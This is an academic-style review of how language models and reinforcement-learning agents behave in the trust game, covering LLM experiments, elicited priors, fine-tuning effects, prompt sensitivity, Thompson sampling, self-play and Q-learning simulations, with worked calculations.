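Xie and colleagues also ran 16 repeated games in which GPT-4 played both roles. They looked for three patterns they had seen in human play: trustees usually return more than the trustor sent, the share returned stays fairly steady until the last round, and the amounts don't change sharply between rounds. GPT-4 showed the first two patterns in 14 of the 16 games and the third in all of them. GPT-3.5 showed the patterns in between 7 and 10 games. These patterns describe calm play, though, and the stop-and-start trustor in Hula and colleagues' example would probably be too unsteady to fit them.

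Xie and colleagues also used the models' written beliefs and intentions to rule out the possibility that the models were sending random amounts. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that such written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why a model acted. Comparing the trust game with the gift game avoids this problem because it relies only on the amounts sent. Cox's results had been in print for years, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them, but a model that was simply recalling them should have sent much less in the gift game.

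The amounts also depended on the partner. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more to a trustee identified as a woman than to an unspecified player, and $0.21 less to one identified as a man. Vicuna-33b sent $0.40 more to a human and $0.84 less to another language model. Most of the models favoured women and humans. Dvorak and colleagues' participants also trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted each other, so the models may have learned this attitude from people, although these experiments can't show where it came from.

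When the researchers added "you must not trust the other player" to the prompt, most models sent less money. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, sent $1.26 less. Fewer models sent more when told "you need to trust the other player". Only a few, including GPT-4, responded as intended to both instructions.

### Stated beliefs and actual amounts

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked language models which kinds of people trust more and checked whether each model's answers predict how it plays the games. If they do, a researcher could ask the model instead of running the games. The study used Google's Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

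For each of nine attributes, such as age or openness to new experience, the researchers asked the model to rank groups of people by how trusting they would be. They then had the model play the trustor as 50 different characters and ranked the same groups by how much the characters in each group sent. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if reversed, and around 0 if unrelated.

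For both Gemma and the smaller Llama, the median correlation across attributes was 0.40 when the question included the rules of the game and 0.80 when it left the game out and asked only about trust between people. For the larger Llama, the medians were 0.50 and 0.49, so overall, explaining the game didn't help. In every test, the rankings agreed perfectly for openness but the correlation was negative for education, where the models' beliefs about who trusts more were, if anything, the opposite of how they played.

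Some of the individual correlations mean little. An attribute with two values, as citizenship presumably is, can only score 1 or −1, and dividing 50 characters among several levels of education leaves few at each level. The models failed more clearly when asked to predict amounts in dollars, where they overstated how much personality matters. The share of the variation in amounts explained by openness was more than 50 percentage points higher in their predictions than it actually was.

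Mannekote and colleagues also tried to make the characters' play match the model's beliefs by adding the model's own ranking to the role-playing prompt. This raised the correlation between the two from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but Gemma's fell from 0.40 to about zero. When they then supplied an altered ranking that correlated at 0.80 with the model's own, the characters' play followed it only weakly, with correlations of 0.30 for the larger Llama, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for the smaller Llama. A researcher who wants to simulate a society where, say, older people are more trusting can't assume that writing this into the prompt will make the older characters play that way.

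The models also weren't very good at predicting their own behavior over time. In repeated games against trustees who always returned $1, $3 or $5, the models' forecasts of how much they would send mostly got less accurate the further ahead they went, up to six rounds. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers suggest that models trained to reason at length before answering might be more consistent.

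### How to extract an expected return

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, used a less direct method to find out what a model believes. Their target is the model's *prior* for trustworthiness, meaning the returned shares it considers likely before it knows anything about a particular trustee. The method works like this:

1. The researchers choose a starting share *r*, such as 0.5.
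2. A program generates five past exchanges in which trustors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. Each dollar of the tripled money comes back with probability *r*, so the returns vary by chance around that share.
3. The model reads the five exchanges and predicts, with a single number from 0 to 1, what share the next trustee will return.
4. The prediction becomes the new *r*, the program generates five new exchanges from it, and the cycle repeats until the model has made 30 predictions.

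Each prediction blends the evidence with the prior. Yan and colleagues describe the prior with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. It acts as if the model had already watched trustees return α dollars and keep β. In every batch the trustees receive $75 in total. If they return *S* dollars of it, the average of the updated belief is

(α + *S*) / (α + β + 75).

Suppose a model has α = 6.3 and β = 10.7, so its prior averages 0.37. Starting from *r* = 0.5, the trustees return about $37.50, and the model predicts 43.8/92, or about 0.48. The program generates the next batch from 0.48, and the next prediction is about 0.46. Each cycle closes nearly a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.37, so after 20 cycles the starting value has almost no effect. The model's input includes only the latest five exchanges, so evidence never builds up against the prior.

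Yan and colleagues ran 270 of these chains for each of 20 models, from nine starting values, and the chains typically settled within 20 cycles. The theory guarantees the full prior only if each prediction is a random draw from the updated belief. If the prediction is the model's average belief, as the researchers describe it, the chain still centres on the right value but its spread is too narrow, by about a third in the example above.

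The human benchmark was an average return of 0.372, from Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments. GPT-4.1's returns came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast returned less than people do, while the distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and one of the Llama models had two peaks. Even modest differences matter because the human average is only just above the break-even return of one third.

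Matching the benchmark is also less impressive than it sounds. Its standard deviation is only 0.114, which appears to measure how much averages vary between experiments. Individual trustees vary far more, as Cox's experiment showed, so a model could match the benchmark and still be badly overconfident about what any one trustee will do.

The method measures the returns a model predicts, not the amount it would send. Yan and colleagues also checked it on returns, by having GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one earlier exchange. The extracted prior predicted GPT-4.1's choices with a typical error of 0.119, slightly lower than the 0.127 for the human prior. The check doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would play as a trustor.

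They then described the trustor to GPT-4.1 as a particular person and asked how much that person would get back. The average answer ranged from 0.298 to 0.447, so by GPT-4.1's estimate some people would lose money by trusting and others would profit. Warmth and competence explained most of the variation. For a trustor who had neither, the expected return was 0.184. Competence alone raised it only to 0.201, warmth alone raised it to 0.345, and both together raised it to 0.448.

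Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate public figures for warmth and competence. It gave Elon Musk 0.40 and 0.99, and Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90. Their formula turns these ratings into expected returns of about 0.30 for Musk and 0.43 for Gandhi, and it explained 81% of the variation across all the personas they tried. But the ratings and the returns came from the same model, so the good fit shows that GPT-4.1 applies its stereotypes consistently. It doesn't show whether real trustees would treat Musk and Gandhi this way.

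### Changing what the model has read

If a model's trust comes from text, then different text should produce different trust. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* by generating four matched collections of about 12,400 articles, reports and forum threads on how people use AI assistants. The tasks and settings were the same in each collection, but the users' main motive differed. Users mostly wanted to help others in the prosocial collection and to exploit others in the antisocial one. In the third they pursued legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth they just wanted to get the task done.

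The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each collection. They gave each copy $10 in a version of Xie and colleagues' trust game, and asked in a separate prompt how much it would expect back if it sent everything. The prosocial copies expected more back from every kind of partner than the antisocial copies did, and sent more to people and to users of AI assistants.

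The comparison with the original model is stranger. These are the results when the prompt gave no record of the partner's past behaviour:

| Partner | Original: expected back from $10 | Original: sent | Antisocial: expected back from $10 | Antisocial: sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $11.30 | $1.54 | $9.73 | $3.47 |
| A user of AI assistants | $10.60 | $0.42 | $7.04 | $3.01 |
| An AI agent | $14.48 | $1.04 | $8.83 | $5.29 |

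The original model sent very little, although it expected a profit from all three partners. The antisocial copies expected a loss from all three but sent more. They also scored much lower on a questionnaire about trust in people, 1.67 out of 5 compared with 4.00. The prosocial copies also sent more than the original, so training in either direction raised the amount sent.

The extra training probably raised the amounts sent, whatever the documents contained. In a related test, copies trained on ordinary web text with 1% antisocial documents sent a stranger $4.38, while copies trained only on antisocial documents sent $3.51. Copies trained on stories about misbehaving AI also sent more than the original to all three partners. A fair test therefore compares trained copies with each other, and in that comparison the antisocial documents did reduce trust.

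Results from a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, support this reading. Its original version sent a stranger $2.30, the prosocial copies $3.40 and the antisocial copies $1.10. The general rise therefore occurred only in Qwen, but the gap between the two kinds of training appeared in both models. The prosocial OLMo copies sent about three times as much as the antisocial ones, but their expected return was slightly lower, $12.60 compared with $13.20.

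Kumar and colleagues also showed the Qwen copies a record of the partner's earlier exchanges. After ten exchanges in which the partner had returned very little, the antisocial copies sent that person $0.08, but they sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. This resembles the swap that Bohnet and Zeckhauser used to isolate betrayal, and the antisocial copies seem biased against people in particular. Sensible caution doesn't explain the difference, because the device's record was just as bad. The prosocial copies sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges and $4.30 after ten, so more evidence of cheating made them send more.

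The original Qwen gave a person nothing when the person could not send money back, whereas GPT-4 was generous in the same kind of game. The antisocial copies gave $3.02 on average, though the amount varied widely between training runs. Some of the money they sent in the trust game may therefore have been a gift as well.

The training collections were deliberately one-sided, and the training lowered scores on some standard tests, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial models. But even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, the copies endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after web text alone. Developers who train on news and research about AI misuse could unintentionally change how their models treat people.

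### The same game in forty wordings

The trust level depends on how the prompt describes the game, even when the model and the partner stay the same. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games, changing the story but keeping the choices and payoffs the same. They also varied the sums at stake within each description.

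They then used some of the descriptions to fit a simple formula that predicts a model's choices from the stakes, and applied it to a description they had left out. They compared it with a formula fitted to the left-out description itself. Their measure of the gap between the two formulas runs from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.5 means that a score between 0 and 1, computed from the predictions and the actual choices, could differ by as much as 0.5 on average depending on which formula produced the predictions.

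Across four small or medium-sized models, the average gap was 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.525 for the trust game. The trust game tied with the dictator game for the worst result of the seven. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the trust-game gap by 8% overall but widened it by 38% for one of the Llama models.

This is strong evidence that a trust level measured with one prompt may not hold for another. The measure is a worst case, so it doesn't show how many dollars the amount would change. Sensitivity to wording may be humanlike, since people also bring different norms to a game depending on how they understand it. Even so, a developer who tests a model with one description and deploys it with another can't assume that the trust level will stay the same.

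A persona's effect also depends on the model. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas on four small open models in a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. Two of the models cooperated throughout most sessions, even though the personas included a cynic and a man bent on revenge. The other two varied their play much more.

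A model's trust level therefore means little without the conditions under which it was measured. The original Qwen3-32B sent 4% of its endowment to an unknown user of AI assistants, 15% to an unknown person, and 62% to a person with a good record. It sent 39% even to a person with a bad record, more than to an unknown person. A useful report of a trust level would give the model version, the exact prompt, the persona, the description of the partner and any record of past play.

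### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers nevertheless use language models in place of human participants. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a simulation project that ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through the trust game, the dictator game and a seven-round repeated game. Yan and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for the public to estimate how people would respond to different trustors.

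One reason to do this is that a model can play thousands of games in an afternoon, for little money, in settings where an experiment with people would be slow or unethical. Some evidence also supports it. GPT-4 responded to odds much as people do and sent a similar amount in the standard game, and GPT-4.1's expected returns are close to the human average. Someone who needs only a group average doesn't need the model to share anyone's motives. Jackson and colleagues' mixtures of player types suggest that careful prompting can also reproduce much of the variation among people.

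Researchers can confirm that a model matches human play only where they already have human data, but a stand-in is most useful where they have none. GPT-4's error grew from about 90 cents in Cox's trust game to $2.70 in the gift game, which has different rules. Anyone who had validated GPT-4 on the trust game alone would have greatly overestimated human generosity. Mannekote and colleagues' results suggest that personas don't solve this problem, since the models didn't reliably apply their own beliefs about different groups, let alone beliefs a researcher supplied. A newer model may also play differently from the validated one it replaces, as the low returns expected by GPT-5.2 illustrate.

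The case against using language models in place of human participants seems stronger the more a study depends on exact amounts or on conditions nobody has tried with people. It is weaker for pilot work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of several designs to run. For a developer who wants an agent with human levels of trust, a language model is a cheap starting point, but the developer would still have to compare it with people in the relevant games, including at least one where the recipient cannot send anything back.

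## Learning from payoffs against partners who do not change

Clones learn how much to trust from recorded human games, and language models learn it from human writing. A payoff-driven learner needs no human data because it learns from its own winnings. In the simplest version, the trustees follow the same rule no matter what the trustor learns.

### The threshold

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, worked out how much such a trustor should send. Let *x* be its trust level and *m* the multiplier. Suppose the trustee returns a share *a* of the multiplied money with probability *p*, and otherwise keeps all of it. For each dollar of its endowment, the trustor keeps 1 − *x* and gets back *m* × *a* × *x* with probability *p*. On average it ends with

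1 − *x* + *m a p x* = 1 + (*m a p* − 1) *x*.

The product *m a p* is the average number of dollars that come back for each dollar sent. The trustor should send everything if this product is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. At exactly 1, all amounts earn the same. Equivalently, the trustor can compare *a p*, the share that the trustee returns on average, with the break-even return, 1/*m*.

Nobandegani and colleagues show that the answer is still to send all or nothing even if trustees reward larger transfers. Suppose *a* and *p* both rise in proportion to *x*, and full trust brings back $1.50 per dollar on average. The average profit per dollar of endowment is then 1.5*x*³ − *x*. On average, a trustor with $10 loses $3.13 by sending half and gains $5 by sending everything. The profit curve bends upwards along its whole length, so its highest point is at one end.

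### Learning the odds

Nobandegani and colleagues checked the formula by simulating a trustor that doesn't know how often trustees return money. It learns by Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing among options with uncertain rewards.

The learner can send eleven different shares of its endowment, from nothing to everything in steps of 10%. For each share, it counts how many times the trustee returned something and how many times the trustee returned nothing. These two counts define a Beta distribution over the probability of a return. The distribution is flat at first and narrows as the counts grow. Before each game, the learner draws a probability for each share from its distribution. It calculates what each share would earn if the draws were correct, sends the share with the highest result, and updates that share's counts with the outcome.

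Suppose the learner has $10, the multiplier is three, and trustees return either half of what they receive or nothing. Sending everything then brings back either $15 or nothing. If the learner draws a probability of 0.8 that the trustee returns half, the expected return is $12, which is more than the $10 it could keep. With a draw of 0.5, the expected return is only $7.50. Sending everything beats keeping the money when the draw is above two thirds, which happens a third of the time at first.

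Now suppose only half of the trustees return anything. After 20 games of full trust with 10 returns, about 6% of the draws are still above two thirds. After 80 games with 40 returns, about 0.1% are. The learner tests full trust less and less often but never rules it out.

Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten learners for 20,000 games each, always with a multiplier of three. Full trust returned an average of 75 cents per dollar in one condition and $1.50 in the other. They tried each condition with returns that didn't depend on the amount sent, and with shares and probabilities that rose with the amount or with its square. The learners eventually sent nothing in every version of the first condition and everything in every version of the second, as the formula predicts.

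This test was fairly easy. The learner knew the multiplier and the share that trustees would return for each amount if they returned anything, so it had to learn only how likely they were to do so. It could also rule out some amounts without trying them. In one version of the 75-cent condition, trustees who returned anything after the learner sent $6 of its $10 (a trust level of 0.6) returned only 30% of the money they received. Even a guaranteed return would have left the learner with $9.40, so it never tried sending $6. An agent that plays with strangers would have to learn the shares too. Human trustees also tend to return amounts much closer to break-even than the trustees in either condition did.

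### Average people as training partners

*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the experiments Johnson and Mislin pooled, trustors sent an average of 50% of their money and trustees returned an average of 37% of what they received. None of these researchers put the averages into the formula, but with a multiplier of three, 3 × 0.37 = 1.11, which is above 1. A learner trained against trustees like these would therefore send all $10 and get back $11.10 on average, a gain of $1.10. A clone of the trustors would keep sending about $5 and gain about 55 cents.

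If trustees returned 32% instead, a drop of five percentage points, the product would be 0.96 and the learner would send nothing, so its trust level would fall from 1 to 0. The clone would still send about $5, keeping its trust level at about 0.5, because the records of what trustors sent haven't changed. It would lose 20 cents a game.

A learner would also need many games to detect such a small profit. Suppose 74% of trustees return half of the tripled money and the rest return nothing, so that each dollar sent again brings back $1.11 on average. After about 140 games of full trust, the typical error in the learner's estimate is still half as large as the 11-cent profit.

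The 37% figure is a rough guide at best. In the earlier version of their analysis, Johnson and Mislin combined experiments that doubled the money with ones that tripled it, though the two have different break-even returns. They also have only one average return per experiment, which doesn't show what a learner responds to, namely how much trustees return for each amount.

The profit from trusting also depends on whether the returned share is a share of the tripled transfer alone or of everything the trustee holds. Kovacs and colleagues ran the trust game with 7,236 people in six countries, and trustees returned 34% on average of a total that included 10 units of their own. When a trustee was sent 5 units, which tripled to 15, they held 25 in total and returned 37% of them, or about 9.25 units. That is 1.85 units for each unit sent, so trusting with half of the endowment was very profitable.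 Applying the 34% average to the tripled transfer alone would give only 1.02 units for each unit sent and wrongly suggest that trusting barely breaks even.

### People do not switch at the threshold

Payoff learners and people differ most clearly when returns are far from break-even. When Li, Lin and colleagues ran the trust game with Chinese students in 2019 and 2020 (*Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, 2021), trustors lost heavily on average. In the field experiments reported in *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts*, trustees returned 64% of the tripled money, partly because they could add money of their own.

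| Experiment | Back per dollar sent | People sent | A payoff learner would send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | $0.60 | 29% | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | $0.47 | 38% | Nothing |
| Johnson and Mislin, pooled | $1.11 | 50% | Everything |
| *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts* | $1.92 | 46% | Everything |

The last column is calculated as if trustees return the same share however much they receive. People sent between 29% and 50% in all four cases, although the returns differed by a factor of four. An agent trained to imitate the trustors in Li and colleagues' study would have copied a habit that loses money.

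Ignorance of the odds could explain some of this, because most people in these experiments played once or a few times and could not learn the odds over thousands of games. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, ruled out that explanation by telling trustors the odds. Each student could keep $5 or send it to a trustee, who would receive $20 and either return $10 or keep everything. One group learned that their chance of getting the $10 was 46%, which made trusting worth $4.60 on average, while the other group's chance was 80%, which made it worth $8.

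A payoff learner would never trust when the chance of being repaid is 46% and would always trust when it is 80%. Among students given the 46% chance, 54% trusted a person and 29% bet on a lottery with the same odds. Xie and colleagues used these figures as the human comparison for GPT-4. At 80%, trust rose only to 70%, while betting on the lottery rose to 78%. The groups had only 35 and 40 students, and the rise in trust was not statistically significant, but the odds clearly mattered more in the lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that people avoid showing a particular person that they distrust them, even anonymously and at a cost.

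Earlier experiments by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer suggest that this reluctance can be profitable. *Trust versus Rationality* reports two studies in which only 30% of participants should have trusted, given the odds they expected and the odds they would have demanded in a lottery. But 64% and 56% did trust, and 79% and 90% of trustees repaid them. A payoff learner would also have trusted at these repayment rates, but only because trusting earned more money.

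Expected profit has only a small influence on people. Kovacs and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about 7% of the variation in the amounts people sent, and that giving in a dictator game, where the other player can't return anything, accounts for about 12%. Payoff learners with no other aims would give nothing in a dictator game or in Cox's gift game, so dictator-game giving would account for none of the variation in what they send.

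*AI Agents Learn to Trust*, a companion to the 2023 paper, concludes that trust can arise from pure self-interest and describes this as a step towards AI agents whose values match human ones. The simulations support the conclusion about self-interest, but they only weakly support the claim about values, because the learner sends money only when it expects to profit.

### Risk

The all-or-nothing result depends on a learner that cares only about its average winnings. Suppose the designer rewards it with the logarithm of its final money instead, so that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Trustees again return half of the tripled money with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The trustor now chooses *x* to maximise

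*p* log(1 + 0.5*x*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*).

The best trust level for the cautious trustor is 3*p* − 2, or zero if that is negative. Here *p* is the share of trustees who repay. When 74% of trustees repay, this trustor sends $2.20 of its $10, and it would send half only if five in six repaid. A trustor that cares about average money sends everything once more than two thirds of trustees repay. The cautious trustor starts sending at the same point but increases the amount gradually as *p* rises.

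A payoff learner could therefore send intermediate amounts, as people do, if its designer chose a reward that penalises risk. If the reward is simply money, losses during training don't make the learner cautious, because good and bad luck average out over thousands of games and it still ends up sending everything or nothing.

### Returns that depend on the amount

The learner can also settle on an intermediate amount if trustees return a smaller share of larger sums. Suppose trustees return 56% of the tripled money when the learner sends $1, and the share falls by four percentage points for each additional dollar. Sending $3 then earns $1.32 on average, while sending all $10 loses $4. The learner would choose $3 even if it were risk-neutral.

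A learner trained on the returns in the small 1995 experiment would also prefer sending $5 to sending $10, even though the pooled average suggests that sending everything is best.

Other trustees return a larger share when they receive more, as in both experiments of *How facemasks shape trust in social interactions*. This pushes a learner towards investing everything or nothing. Li and colleagues' figures suggest, if anything, that larger investments brought back more per dollar, although they report that the rate of return fell as investments rose. The average return was 60% of the investment in 2019 and 47% in 2020, but 71% and 68% when estimated by their regression, which gives large investments more weight.

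To predict what a payoff learner will do, a designer therefore needs to know how much trustees would return for every amount a trustor could send. Kovacs and colleagues used what economists call the strategy method, asking each trustee how much they would return for each of the eleven possible amounts.

### What a learner misses when it stops sending

A trustor that expects too much of trustees sends money, loses some of it, and corrects its estimate, but one that expects too little sends nothing and so never finds out that it was wrong.

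This can make a simple learner stop trusting even when trust is profitable. Suppose again that 74% of trustees return $15 after receiving full trust and the rest return nothing. A learner sends its $10 as long as its past returns average at least $10, and otherwise keeps the money. In the first game, 26% of such learners meet a trustee who returns nothing, and they never send again. Others stop later, when losses pull their average below $10. About 70% of all the learners eventually stop for good, although sending would have earned them $1.10 a game on average.

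Thompson sampling avoids this trap because the learner occasionally draws an optimistic probability and tries again. The extra attempts lose money if the trustees really are untrustworthy, so the designer has to decide how much to spend on finding out. If the developer stops training the agent before releasing it, the exploration stops too, and an agent that is too distrustful at that point will stay that way.

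Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed in *Why So Cynical?* that people face the same problem. The psychologist Jeremy Dean gives the main figures in *The Trust Gap*. The 120 participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided, for each person, whether to hand over €7.50. The other person would then have €30 and could share it equally or keep it. Participants expected 52% of these people to share, but 80% did. Since sharing doubled the participant's money, trusting paid if more than half shared. Participants therefore thought trusting barely paid, but it earned an average profit of 60%.

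Some participants learned what the other person had decided only if they had trusted that person, others always learned it, and a third group never did. Among those who always learned it, the average estimate rose to 71%, and they trusted 70% of the time. *Trust as a personal resource*, a later account by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, says this group's bias vanished, but 71% is still below the true 80%. The other two groups remained too pessimistic.

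Everyone was already too pessimistic before the videos began, and one-sided feedback failed to correct this, which is the same problem the simple learner has. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such feedback causes pessimism.

A designer can give an artificial trustor the more complete kind of feedback if recorded trustees have answered for every possible amount. After each game, the training program can then calculate what all eleven amounts would have earned, so the trustor learns that sending money is profitable even while it sends nothing. This fails when the trustees are learning too, because the recorded answers stop describing how they behave.

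## Self-play, where both sides learn from payoffs

Nobandegani and colleagues' trustors learned against trustees whose rule never changed. In self-play, the trustee also learns, and its only reward is its own money. The trustor can still compare the average return with the break-even return, but that average now depends on what the trustee has learned from the amounts the trustor sends.

### How self-play can end in distrust

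Suppose trustors and trustees train together on the tripling game and meet a new anonymous partner every time. To keep the numbers simple, the trustor sends either all $10 or nothing, and the trustee returns either half of the $30 or nothing. Training should then go like this:

1. The trustee earns $30 by keeping everything and $15 by sharing, so training makes keeping more likely.
2. Nothing the trustee does in one game changes what it receives in a later one, so keeping the money has no cost.
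3. The trustor's training follows these returns. Once trustees share less than two thirds of the time, sending loses money on average, and training makes it less likely.
4. Random exploration fades, so the trustor eventually stops sending even by accident.

Trust ends at zero, the same outcome as backward induction, although neither agent has reasoned about the other. Trust may rise before it falls. If the trustee starts out sharing 80% of the time, sending is profitable and the trustor learns to do it more often. But the trustee then receives money more often, which gives it more chances to learn that keeping the money earns more than sharing it.

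Trust can fall to zero even if the trustee never becomes completely selfish. If the trustor stops sending while trustees still share 60% of the time, the trustee may never learn to keep everything, but the trust level is still zero. Whether exploration fades matters even less, because it only affects how close to zero trust gets. A trustor that picks at random between its two actions in 5% of games will keep sending in 2.5% of them.

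The most important step in the argument is the claim that keeping the money doesn't reduce the trustee's later payoffs. This is true for strangers who play once and never hear of each other again, but not when the same two agents keep meeting and the trustor remembers what happened.

### When the partners meet again

A short calculation shows how much this changes. It uses standard reasoning about repeated games and does not come from the studies of learning agents below.

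In this repeated game, the roles are fixed and neither player knows which round is last. In each round the trustor has 1 unit and sends *x* of it, the experimenter multiplies *x* by *m*, and the trustee returns a share *w* of the result. If the trustee ever returns less than *w*, the trustor stops sending for good. The *discount factor*, *d*, is what a unit of money in the next round is worth now.

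A trustee that always returns *w* keeps (1 − *w*)*mx* in every round. The present value of that income is

(1 − *w*)*mx* × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (1 − *w*)*mx* / (1 − *d*).

A trustee that cheats might as well keep everything, which earns it *mx* once and nothing afterwards. Returning is at least as good as cheating if

(1 − *w*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *w* ≤ *d*.

The trustor, for its part, has no reason to stop sending as long as *w* is at least the break-even return, 1/*m*. Trust can therefore last if

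1/*m* ≤ *w* ≤ *d*.

With a multiplier of three and a discount factor of 0.9, any returned share from one third to 0.9 satisfies both players. If the trustor sends everything and the trustee returns half, the trustee earns 1.5 units a round, for a discounted total of 15, compared with the 3 units it could get immediately by cheating. At a share of 0.9, it earns 0.3 a round, for a total of 3, the same as cheating. If the discount factor is below 1/*m*, no share satisfies both players.

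The trustor's threat to stop for good is credible. Once trust has ended, the trustee expects no further transfers and would keep any that arrived, so the trustor has no reason to start sending again.

The discount factor can stand for impatience or for the chance that another round takes place. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) use such a chance to set the length of the repeated games in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Two selfish players can have a reason to trust each other in such a game, but not in one that lasts exactly ten rounds.

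### Many trust levels from the same payoffs

Neither condition depends on the amount sent, *x*, so a pair that settles on sending 10% of the endowment is as stable as a pair that settles on sending all of it. Equilibrium distrust, where the trustor sends nothing, is also stable. The arrangements below are all equilibria for a $10 endowment, a multiplier of three and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Trustor sends | Trustee returns | Trustor ends each round with | Trustee ends each round with |
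|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| $1 | Half | $10.50 | $1.50 |
| $10 | A third | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| $10 | Half | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $10 | Nine tenths | $27.00 | $3.00 |

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Han and colleagues trace it to a 1986 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, and stress that cooperation depends on the players having enough information to respond to each other's past actions.

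Fixing the payoffs and the discount factor therefore does not fix the trust level. Both players would prefer sending $10 and returning half to sending $1 and returning half, but they disagree about whether the trustee should return a third or nine tenths. The calculation also does not show that two agents who begin by acting at random would ever reach any particular equilibrium.

### Learning with two tables

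In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated such agents to explain why people trust. Their agents use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of values. Each entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates how much reward the agent will collect, now and later, if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it chooses at random.

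Two players take turns as trustor and trustee, so each has one table for each role. The situation is what happened in the previous round: whether the trustor sent or kept, combined with whether the trustee chose to return or keep. That makes four situations with two actions each, or eight entries per table. After each round the agent updates the entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + *d* × the highest *Q* in the next situation].

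Here *r* is the money from this round, and α is the learning rate, the weight on the newest experience. Suppose a trustee's entry for returning money is 5. The trustee returns half of 3 units and keeps 1.5, and the best entry in its next situation is 8. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1.5 + 7.2) = 5.37. With a learning rate of 0.9, it would be 8.33, because a single round would overwrite most of the old entry.

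In the main simulations, the multiplier was three, the trustor could send everything or nothing, and the trustee could return half or nothing. Zheng and colleagues tried learning rates and discount factors from 0 to 1. Agents that both sent and returned made up more than 60% of the total only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high.

Even then, trust collapsed at first. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, trustees soon learned that keeping the money paid better, trustors lost money, and sending declined for about 100 rounds, much as the argument for distrust predicts. Trustees that kept everything then received so little that keeping was no longer better than returning. They began to return money, which led trustors to send more, and each change reinforced the other. The tables settled after roughly a million rounds. Trustees then returned money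 in every situation, while trustors sent money after the trustee had chosen to return it and kept their money after the trustee had not.

The two kinds of failure have different causes. When the discount factor was 0.1, trust could not develop because returning half is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.5 (by the condition for fixed roles, which is at least a rough guide here). When the learning rate was 0.9 and the discount factor was high, lasting trust would have been an equilibrium, but the agents forgot past payoffs too quickly to learn it.

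The figure of 100 rounds is weak evidence about trust in general because it depends on the exploration and learning rates. Zheng and colleagues started both rates high and lowered them during training. By their formulas, the agents acted entirely at random for the first 16 rounds, and in round 100 they still chose at random 40% of the time and gave the newest experience a weight of 60%. When they held both rates constant from the start, the agents reached the same result but took much longer.

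The simulation also makes recovery easier than it would be in an ordinary trust game. The trustee chooses between returning and keeping in every round, even when it has received nothing, and the trustor's next decision depends partly on that choice. A trustee can therefore signal, without giving up any money, that it would have returned some, and the trained trustor responds by sending. In the ordinary game, a trustee that receives nothing has no decision to make, so a trustor that has stopped sending gets no sign that the trustee has changed.

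### What the simulated limits mean

Zheng and colleagues then varied the multiplier *m*, the amount sent and the returned share, keeping the discount factor at 0.9. Trust appeared only when the returned share was at least about 1/*m*, as the trustor's condition requires. It disappeared when the share was above about 0.8, whatever the multiplier, and reached high levels only when the share was below about 0.5.

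They read the two upper limits as a sign of fairness, since trustees seemed to insist on keeping at least 20% of the money, and at least half for full trust. But these agents have no preference for fairness. Their only reward is money, which can be enough to produce such limits. In the derived condition, the trustee's limit is *w* ≤ *d* and the multiplier cancels out, so unsurprisingly the simulated limit doesn't depend on the multiplier either.

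The exact numbers may have similar explanations. The derived limit is 0.9 instead of 0.8, but it assumes fixed roles. If the players alternate and the discount applies to every round, a trustee's next turn in that role is two rounds away, which would lower the limit to 0.9², or 0.81. The limit near one half could come from forgiveness. A trustor that punishes cheating for one round and then resumes costs the trustee only one round's income, so returning pays only if

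*w* ≤ *d* / (1 + *d*),

which is 0.47 for a discount factor of 0.9. The trained trustors did forgive quickly. Neither calculation comes from the paper, and both simplify how its agents learn, so they show only that fairness isn't needed to explain the limits.

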